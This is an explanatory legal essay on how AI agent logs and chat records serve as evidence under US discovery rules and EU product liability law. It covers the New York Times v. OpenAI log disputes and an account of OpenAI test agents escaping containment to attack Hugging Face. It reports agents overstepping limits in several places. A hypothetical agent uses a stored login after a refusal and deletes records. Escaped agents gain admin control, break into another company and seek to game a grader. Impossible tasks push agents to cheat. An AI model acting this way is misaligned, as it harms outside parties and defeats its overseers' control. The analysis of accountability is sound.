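Federal discovery must be proportional, which means a judge weighs the likely value of the evidence against the burden of producing it. The judge also considers the amount at stake, each side's resources and who has access to the information. In a $400,000 case, a request for one transcript is easy to justify, but a request to search the developer's two million transcripts from the month before is not. The contractor would probably do better to ask for a random sample of a thousand, and for more if the sample contains several similar incidents.

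A company can't defeat a request simply by quoting a large cost. In the MiDAS litigation, the state agency estimated that checking contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The court didn't accept this cost as a reason to withhold the emails, because the agency controlled how it did the checking.

Developers will also say that their logs and code contain trade secrets. Judges usually respond with a protective order that limits who can see the material and how they can use it, but some courts refuse access altogether. Cen and colleagues found 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA mixtures, and in 21 the court did not order disclosure. In one of the other three, the company had offered to let the defense inspect the code only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. A New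 Jersey appeals court considered those terms too burdensome to allow a meaningful review.

The contractor needs much less than a defendant who wants to audit a whole program. A transcript of the firm's own run reveals little about how the model works, although the developer's standing instructions may be confidential. The code for the approval box is a small part of the product.

Cen and colleagues propose a test for these disputes. A judge would first ask whether the person seeking access needs it to prove the claim, and could prove the claim with it. The judge would then compare the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim, and favor the request if

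benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access.

Finally, the company could offer a safer substitute if it was equally useful. The benefit is what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and the risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose the minimum here is the transcript and the approval code, with a benefit of $50,000 and a risk of $1,000, a ratio of 50. A sample of other runs with a benefit of $150,000 and a risk of $2,000 would pass because its ratio is higher, at 75.

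However, the test can approve requests for evidence that would be of little use. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, might cost $500 million to recreate. If disclosing them under strict security carried a risk of $5 million, the ratio would be 100 and the request would pass easily, even though the contractor would learn almost nothing about the approval box from them. Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail, so they probably need to measure benefit by how much the access would help prove the claim. More usefully, they suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a developer that won't release its code could let the contractor's expert test the approval box on a supervised computer.

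### When the duty to preserve begins

Once a party should expect a lawsuit, it has to suspend the routine deletion of relevant records. Lawyers call this a litigation hold.

Suppose the agent deleted the contractor's records on June 1, and the transcript on Jones's laptop and the developer's copy both expire after 30 days. If the contractor's lawyer first writes six weeks after the deletion, the letter arrives on July 13, 12 days after both copies would be gone.

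The firm should not have waited for that letter. A business that has just wiped a client's books can reasonably expect a claim, so its duty to preserve the log probably began when it discovered the loss. But the developer may not have known about the run until July 13. If so, it did nothing wrong by letting its copy expire.

The contractor's lawyer should therefore write to every company involved within days, even if it isn't yet clear whom to sue. The letter should identify the firm's account, the agent, the date and the approximate time, because the developer needs these details to find the run and preserve its log. The contractor may need to get them from the firm first. A letter doesn't automatically create a duty to preserve the log if a company has no reason to expect a lawsuit, but a developer would struggle to claim it had no reason after learning that its agent had deleted someone's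 records.

The contractor has a duty to preserve evidence too. It should copy the damaged account before anyone starts repairing it, and keep its old backups, its emails with the firm, and the invoices for rebuilding its books.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence. It doesn't create the duty to preserve, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains, but sets out what a judge can do after a breach. The judge asks these questions in order:

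1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the record before it disappeared?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the record or replace it through other discovery?
4. If the answers so far are yes, did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss.
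5. Did the party act with the intent to deprive the other side of the record? Only then can the judge presume that the record was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

The penalties in step 5 include an adverse inference, a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed that inference even when the party had only been negligent. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, the new rule ended this for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence. A company that carelessly scraps a crashed car may therefore face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly lets a log expire.

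Judges rarely see a written order to destroy evidence, so they usually have to infer intent from timing, selective deletion or false explanations. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that intent need only be shown to be more likely than not. Intent is still hard to prove. In *Benavides*, the missing snapshot did not persuade the judge that Tesla had withheld data on purpose.

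In the bookkeeping case, the outcome would depend on who lost the record and what they knew.

| What happened | Does Rule 37(e) apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's copy expires on July 1, before anyone has told the developer about the deletion | No, because its duty had not begun | No penalty |
| The contractor threatens to sue on June 3, but the firm forgets to switch off automatic deletion | Yes, if nobody else has a copy | The jury may hear about the loss, but gets no instruction to assume the worst |
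| After the threat, a manager at the firm cuts the retention period from 30 days to one | Yes, if nobody else has a copy | An adverse inference or worse, if the judge finds intent |
| Under a no-retention contract, the developer never stored the run | No, because the developer had no record to lose | No penalty |
| The software never logged the refused call | No, for the same reason | No penalty |

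A no-retention contract covers only the provider's copy, so the agent software may still write a transcript on the firm's laptop. That would be the only transcript, so the contractor could not check it against a provider's copy. Signing such a contract before any dispute is normally lawful, and a business that handles clients' financial records has good reasons to want one. If the firm keeps using the agent after the contractor threatens to sue, a judge might require it to start keeping transcripts of later runs that could be relevant.

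### Records that nobody created

Rule 37(e) applies to lost information, so it gives the contractor no remedy for a record that never existed. This is a serious limitation in AI cases, because much of what a plaintiff wants is information the company chose not to collect.

Cen and colleagues describe cases in which the needed records were never created. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets. The court ordered the state to disclose the program's methods and data, but the plaintiffs couldn't get test records because the state had never tested the program for accuracy or bias. In a Connecticut case over a tenant-screening program, the company recorded race only for applicants whom the program had matched to a criminal record, so nobody could calculate whether the program flagged some racial groups more often.

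A record that is soon deleted creates a similar problem. Canadian immigration officers used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook to process visa applications, and the department deleted its working material every day, so the spreadsheet was gone by the time an applicant received a refusal and found a lawyer. A judge wrote in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" but did not order a change.

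The refused call and the wording of the approval box are gaps of this kind in the bookkeeping log. The contractor could argue that a careful developer would have logged both, but the failure to log them didn't cause the records to be deleted. The contractor would still have to prove that some other carelessness or defect caused the loss. To fill the gaps, it could question Jones under oath about the box and check the code and the invoice tool's records.

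### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

The best-known dispute over AI logs is in a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar suits. They claim, in part, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so they wanted its output logs, which record what users asked and what ChatGPT answered.

The *Times* asked OpenAI to preserve this material in January 2024. According to Cen and colleagues, the publishers learned only that November that OpenAI had not been doing so. On May 13, 2025, after OpenAI failed to confirm that it would take any steps without an order, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told it to stop deleting output logs and to store separately any that were due for deletion. OpenAI objected that keeping chats users had chosen to delete would break its promises to them and violate privacy laws. District Judge Sidney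 Stein upheld Wang's order in June.

The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and keep preserving logs linked to web domains that the publishers identified. The order had covered about four and a half months of chats, but it couldn't restore anything OpenAI had deleted earlier.

The next dispute was over how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted that number as a first step, but OpenAI then refused to produce the whole sample and offered instead to search it for chats involving their work. Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025 and again in December.

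OpenAI said the demand invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Wang answered that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since OpenAI would remove identifying details and a protective order covered the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein agreed on January 5, 2026, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

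The chats that don't match are useful because a file containing only copied articles would show that copying happened, but not how often. For the same reason, the contractor should ask for a sample of all the runs in which a tool refused a request, including those in which the agent stopped and asked.

Removing personal details can also ruin a log. OpenAI's first version of the sample had more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per chat, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January 2026. This could be a bigger problem for agent logs, because account names and file paths are often the evidence that an agent used the wrong login.

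In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but put off deciding a request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers filed a much broader sanctions motion on July 9 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI destroyed almost all its API logs, deleted billions of consumer chats and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the chats selected for the sample, roughly half of those because it had kept deleting chats after Wang's order.

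As evidence of intent, the publishers cite OpenAI's repeated statements to the court that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles. They say OpenAI's own witness, testifying for a second time in April 2026, revealed that the company had already searched large sets of chats. If so, that is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI misled the court, but weaker evidence about why it deleted the chats, since its routine deletion schedules and promises to users would explain many of the losses. The publishers ask Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that ChatGPT copied their work substantially and systematically, and to tell the jury about the deletions. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

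Two of the publishers' allegations matter especially for agents. One concerns API logs. Other companies' software reaches a model through an API, so the developer's copy of a business agent's run would often be an API log. The other is that OpenAI denied having possession, custody or control of its enterprise customers' logs, which is close to the argument that worked for Workday.

The cost is discouraging too. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences before the July motion. A contractor with a $400,000 loss couldn't afford that much litigation and would have to rely on a narrow request made early.

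### When the user has died

People who sue over a chatbot's advice often already have the conversation, because it is in the user's account or on their phone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and used them in their lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI used the same history in its defense, so each side could check the other's quotations against the full text. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a "full reading" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

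Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December in a California state court. According to the complaint, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), this was the first case against an AI company over harm to a third party.

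The estate alleges that OpenAI has not provided the full chat history. The dev.ua article *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide* reports that the family recovered only some of the chats, and that the plaintiffs believe the most recent ones may show how ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and Adams had no right to read her son's account while he was alive. But if OpenAI can rely on a full reading of the chats in the Raine case, it is hard to see why the Adams estate should have to argue from only parts of them. A protective order could keep unrelated parts of the chats out of public view.

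If OpenAI still has the missing chats, the estate would need a judge to order OpenAI to produce them, which is much easier than proving what a deleted record said. Rule 37(e) would not be the right remedy, even in federal court, because the chats would be withheld rather than lost.

The contractor is an outsider like Adams, but it probably starts with even less evidence. Soelberg's family could recover some of his chats, while the contractor has only an empty account and whatever the firm chooses to tell it.

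## What does European law do when the log is missing or withheld?

In a US federal court, the contractor could ask for an adverse inference about a lost log only if the company had meant to deprive it of the record. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, with no proof of intent required. The EU's 27 member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026.

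### Software as a product

The directive replaces one from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make up for a dangerous design. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes. A developer in Europe would therefore gain little by blaming the agent, much as in California.

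In most countries the developer will have a defense if it can prove that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be difficult to prove for the behavior in entry 3, because developers have published reports of agents working around restrictions.

The new rules apply to products released after December 8, 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from December 9, which would have left products released that day under neither directive.) Older agents stay under the old rules, but a product that its maker substantially modifies counts as a new one. Developers often update agents, so an early dispute may well be about whether putting a new model in an old agent is a substantial modification.

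Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer and is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. A business that only uses someone else's agent probably isn't a manufacturer, as Januschewsky argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a guide for small Austrian firms. The bookkeeping firm would therefore probably not be liable under the directive, but the developer could be.

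### From a refusal to a presumed defect

The rules on evidence are in Articles 9 and 10, and they work in this order:

1. The injured person sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At that person's request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
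4. If the damage is of a kind that typically results from the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.
5. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

At the first step, the claimant needs some evidence before getting more, which is a milder version of the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. But an empty account and a session number should usually be enough to make it plausible that an agent deleted the files.

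The second step is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European countries have never had broad discovery. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) cites Belgium, where the government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond existing rules on producing documents. The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, even if that means compiling a new document, such as a readable timeline of the agent's run. The claimant should still ask for the original log, since a timeline can leave out a failed request.

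Article 9 covers only the parties to a lawsuit that has already begun. National law determines whether the claimant can get evidence earlier, or from an outsider such as the hosting company. Germany's rule for automated cars is more generous because it gives an injured third party a right to the data without a lawsuit.

The third step doesn't require proof of intent or even carelessness. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence has to be missing. If the developer hands over six of the seven entries but withholds the reasoning trace, a court could treat that as a failure to disclose, or it could decide the trace is a trade secret and let only the lawyers and experts see it.

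The fourth step could cause trouble because nobody has identified the presumed defect, so a court can't easily say whether a deletion is typical of it. The claimant would presumably reply that the defect is a tendency to delete things outside the task, and that lost files are a typical result.

To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to show that the agent was reasonably safe, for example with its code and test results. A judge is unlikely to be persuaded if the developer produces only the helpful parts of its records. A developer that really has lost the log may also find the rebuttal difficult, because the log might have been its best evidence that a user approved the deletion.

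In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German national chamber of commerce (DIHK) objected that these rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and force companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves from fishing expeditions. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimates that disclosure will cost companies only about €26,000 a year and the state courts €35,000. To reach figures that small, the government probably assumed only a handful of contested requests a year, and it may not have included the documentation that companies prepare in case someone sues.

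### The contractor's books and a family's records

Suppose the bookkeeping case happened in Germany, with an agent released after the new rules began to apply. A retired teacher in Cologne asks the same agent to remove duplicate scans from an online archive of family photographs, letters and birth certificates. When its request is refused, the agent finds a stored login and deletes the whole archive. The teacher pays a specialist €6,000 to recover it.

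| Question | The contractor's books | The teacher's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is claiming? | A company | A private person |
| What did the agent destroy? | Business data | Private data |
| What did it cost? | $400,000 for rebuilding the books and late filing penalties | €6,000 for recovering the data |
| Can the directive apply? | No | Yes, if the agent was defective |

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company, so the contractor's claim fails. If the contractor were a sole trader, the claim would satisfy Article 5 but fail under Article 6, which covers the destruction of data only if the data "are not used for professional purposes". The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that they excluded data used even partly for professional purposes because they wanted to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.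 Purely financial losses aren't covered either.

The exclusion is stricter for data than for objects. A laptop that its owner uses for both work and family is covered, but a spreadsheet used for both is not. If the teacher also gave private lessons, the archive's photographs would still be covered, but the invoices for the lessons would not.

The contractor could still sue under German contract or negligence law, which the directive does not affect, but it could not rely on the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions. Someone who lost €6,000 would therefore have better access to the developer's log than a company that lost $400,000.

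The teacher has a decent case even without the log. A court must also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and an agent that deletes everything when asked to remove duplicates seems comparable. The developer would answer that the teacher clicked "Approve", but it would need the log and the wording of the approval box to prove it.

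The click could reduce the award, because a court may consider the injured person's own fault. If the court put 25% of the blame on the teacher, the teacher would recover €4,500. But a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the developer owes. If the hosting company was partly to blame for accepting a mass deletion without confirmation, the developer would still owe the teacher the full €4,500 and would then have to try to recover a share from the hosting company. The developer can't rely on its terms of service either, since the directive prohibits contracts that limit this liability.

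Under the old directive, the claimant bore the first €500 of property damage. The new one has no such threshold, so small claims are possible. It compensates for material losses such as the specialist's bill. If the photographs could not be recovered, the teacher might receive less despite the greater loss, because German law generally doesn't award money for sentimental value. If the teacher could restore everything from a free backup, they would have no material loss to claim for.

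### Which countries have passed the law

By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament only on October 23. Consultation ended on November 12, and the government had not introduced a bill by December 4. Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the fall.

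A delay in implementing the directive could hurt claimants. Under general EU law, a person usually can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian court might have to apply the existing product liability law, which has no presumption for undisclosed evidence. The court would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible. An injured person might also be able to sue the state for the delay, but that would be less useful than getting the log.

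The national laws may also differ. The directive bars countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules unless it expressly allows them, but the Finnish and Swedish proposals would make it easier to qualify for one of the presumptions of defect. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only for what it calls high-risk systems, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't require anyone to create a log.

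| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

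The six-month minimum gives way if another EU or national law provides otherwise, especially data protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the AI omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to ComplexDiscovery, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

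Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit, grading exams, running critical infrastructure, and certain decisions by police, courts and immigration authorities. The regulated products include medical devices and lifts. An agent's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose, not on how independently it acts or how much damage it could do. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk. The agents that deleted the contractor's books and PocketOS's database probably aren't, and neither are most agents that write code, book travel or answer email.

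A deployer can make an agent high-risk by changing how it is used. If the bookkeeping firm started using its general-purpose agent to choose between job applicants, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duty in Article 12. But some agents that work in a listed area are not classed as high-risk because they only do a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting application forms by date.

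Article 12 doesn't give a detailed list of log fields for most systems. Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as whether a person approved every deletion. It does require logs to serve certain purposes, including a level of traceability that suits the system. The tool-call logs that Guda and colleagues describe might well have failed that requirement, because nobody could link them to an applicant's case. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, could make the requirement more concrete. It went to its final ballot on August 28, 2026.

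### Logs that a company deleted or never made

The directive is much clearer about withheld logs than missing ones. Article 9 applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so on a literal reading, a developer whose log has expired and no longer exists hasn't failed to disclose it. No court has ruled on this yet, and a judge might decide otherwise if the developer deleted the log after learning of the claim.

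| What happened to the log | Revised directive | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has it but disobeys an order to hand it over | The court must presume a defect | The judge may treat the disputed facts as proven |
| The developer deleted it after it should have expected a lawsuit | Unclear; national rules on destroyed evidence may help | An adverse inference, but only if the developer intended to deprive the other side of the log |
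| It expired on schedule before anyone complained | Probably no presumption from non-disclosure | No penalty |
| The software never made it, although a product safety law required logging | The court must presume a defect if the law was meant to prevent this kind of damage | Rule 37(e) does not apply, but breaking a safety law may help to prove fault |
| The software never made it, and no law required it | No presumption from the gap alone | No remedy for the gap |

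The difference from US law is real but easy to exaggerate. Rule 37(e), with its demanding test of intent, applies to records that are gone. If a party still has the record and disobeys a court order to produce it, another part of Rule 37 already lets a US judge take the disputed facts as established. The main European innovation is that the court must apply the presumption, although the defendant can still rebut it.

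When a log never existed, a court should presume a defect under the directive's preamble if the product lacks the logging capability that EU or national law requires. This rule would be powerful for agents if more of them had to keep logs, but the AI Act's logging duty hardly overlaps with the directive. The Act mostly requires logs from systems that decide on jobs, loans and benefits, while the directive excludes discrimination and purely financial losses. A rejected applicant could show that the hiring agent had no log and still have no claim under the directive. The rule would be more useful to someone injured by an AI medical device, but the logging duty for those products doesn't begin until August 2028.

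A missing log can also help the claimant under Article 10(4), which requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them and shows that they are likely. The missing entries could be part of what makes proof so difficult. The preamble also mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

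This matters more in Europe than in the United States. A US plaintiff in an ordinary civil case only has to show that something is more likely than not. Courts in many European countries expect a high degree of probability, and the European Parliament and Council give that as their reason for the presumption. Article 10(4) therefore gives the teacher in Cologne roughly the standard of proof that a US plaintiff already has.

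If the developer in the teacher's case had also never recorded the refused call or the wording of the approval box, it would have nothing to disclose, and the court could presume nothing from the gaps alone. The teacher would have to rely on the obvious malfunction or on Article 10(4). Either might well succeed, but both require more argument than pointing to a refusal to disclose.

### Why data protection law favors short retention

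The teacher would generally have three years to sue from when he or she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The outer limit is ten years after the product's release. A transcript that expires after 30 days, or a log that a company keeps for six months, could easily be gone before the teacher sues.

A company can't keep everything for ten years, because agent logs contain a lot of personal data. Even the short bookkeeping log names Jones, and the full transcript might contain the home addresses of the contractor's customers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the directive leaves unaffected, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Serious breaches can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever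 is higher.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs, so a company has to justify the period it chooses. It can keep data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim, so it could easily justify saving the transcript of a run that deleted someone's archive. Saving two million ordinary transcripts for a decade in case one of them matters would be much harder to justify. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the time, account, action and approval for several years, and to delete most of the text sooner unless the company notices before then that something went wrong.

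Data protection law can also help an injured person. The teacher could ask the developer for a copy of his or her personal data without suing, and the developer would normally have to reply within a month. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient could use this right to get dental records for a possible claim against the dentist. The teacher could also ask the developer to keep data needed for his or her legal claim, which works rather like the preservation letter a US lawyer would send.

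These rights partly fill a gap in the directive, whose disclosure rules apply only after someone has sued. They don't cover the code for the approval box or other customers' runs, and they can't recover a transcript that has already expired. If the contractor is a company, it can't use them, because the GDPR protects only people.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped a claimant like the contractor. A text from the Council of the European Union describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, and it would have applied to any kind of damage that national law compensates.

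Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose and preserve evidence, in some cases before anyone had sued. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. Separately, once a claimant had shown fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did.

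This would have been of limited help to the contractor. The disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, so they wouldn't have applied to a bookkeeping agent's log. For other systems, the presumption about causation would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The contractor would also have had to show that the firm or the developer was at fault, which is what it most needs the log for.

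The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). It also saw no prospect that member states and the European Parliament would agree on the proposal.

The subject came up again in a parliamentary debate on October 22, 2026, after several incidents in which agents attacked outside organizations. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right group, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

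Both arguments are weaker than they sound. Van Sparrentak's comparison mostly supports a law that already exists, because software makers will soon be liable for defects in much the same way as makers of phone chargers. Kokalari's answer overlooks that liability is meant to compensate people. The AI Act can punish a company but doesn't compensate anyone. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). That power gives a regulator access to records but doesn't give the contractor access to them.

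Opponents' better argument is that courts should try out the revised Product Liability Directive before lawmakers add a second set of presumptions. Supporters can reply that experience with that directive won't help the people it excludes. Uuk said that several members of the European Parliament, including the conservative Axel Voss, see gaps in protection for people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments.

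Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well, which is probably where the most serious gap lies. The revised directive applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an unreleased model being tested. The directive also excludes business losses, so it wouldn't compensate another company for damage the model did to its business systems.

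## What did the logs establish after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two AI models in an environment that was supposed to keep its agents off the internet. Hundreds of agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

Several organizations that held some of the records have published reconstructions of the attack. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, and a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI then published a technical report. On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published the results of a joint investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning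 and collaboration* (2026).

| Reconstruction | Records behind it | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 of the agents' actions, matched with its own platform's logs | What the agents did on its systems | Whose agents they were, or what they were told to do |
| OpenAI | The company's own internal records | Which models took part, and what alerts came earlier | Whether an outsider would agree with its account of its own conduct |
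| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent each other | The agents' stated reasons, and gaps in the records | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

### What the victim's logs could show

Hugging Face used its records to identify which credentials the agents had touched and to separate real damage from decoy activity. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told the magazine that the agents made every destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. This finding from Hugging Face's own analysis would help OpenAI if a court had to decide how much harm the agents did.

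Hugging Face had a detailed log of the break-in but could not identify the attacker from it. On July 16 it wrote that it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether a company was hosting that model, so it could not have named a defendant. The contractor in the bookkeeping case knows whose agent deleted its records because it had hired the firm. A victim with no such relationship may have to wait for the agent's owner to come forward.

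Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, contacted Hugging Face the next day about exposed credentials, realized that the two events were probably connected and told Hugging Face. But Stanciuc (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Agent logs would not settle this, but the companies' emails from July 20 should do so easily.

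### The alerts before the attack

For a negligence claim, the most useful part of OpenAI's report is probably its account of the weeks before the attack.

| Date | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
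| July 5 | After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity |

US law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. A plaintiff would therefore argue that OpenAI knew by late June that its agents were escaping their limits. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It could also argue that misusing an internal service is very different from attacking another company. That second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the exact harm doesn't have to be foreseeable, and an agent that had already reached the internet without permission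 could obviously do harm there.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A plaintiff could quote that sentence in court as the company's own statement. The hearsay rule would make it harder for OpenAI to use the report in its own defense. But OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, and they could testify.

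The report doesn't explain what the on-call staff had looked at on June 27, or why they thought the test could continue. A jury would most want to understand their decision to let it continue. Evidence about that would come from staff messages and testimony, since an agent's transcript records what the agent did but not who was watching.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days working at OpenAI over three visits. Unlike Hugging Face, they could read the agents' reasoning traces. They concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim was to learn how an automated grader would score their tests. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

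An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action, as with entry 3 in the bookkeeping log. But similar reasoning across many transcripts is better evidence than one sentence in a single run. It is still evidence about the agents, and an agent's remark that an attack is out of bounds doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

The agents' instructions could help both sides. Each agent was told to solve its test by one approved route and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI can use that to show it never asked for an attack. However, the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. A plaintiff would ask why OpenAI hadn't removed those tasks or watched the agents working on them more closely.

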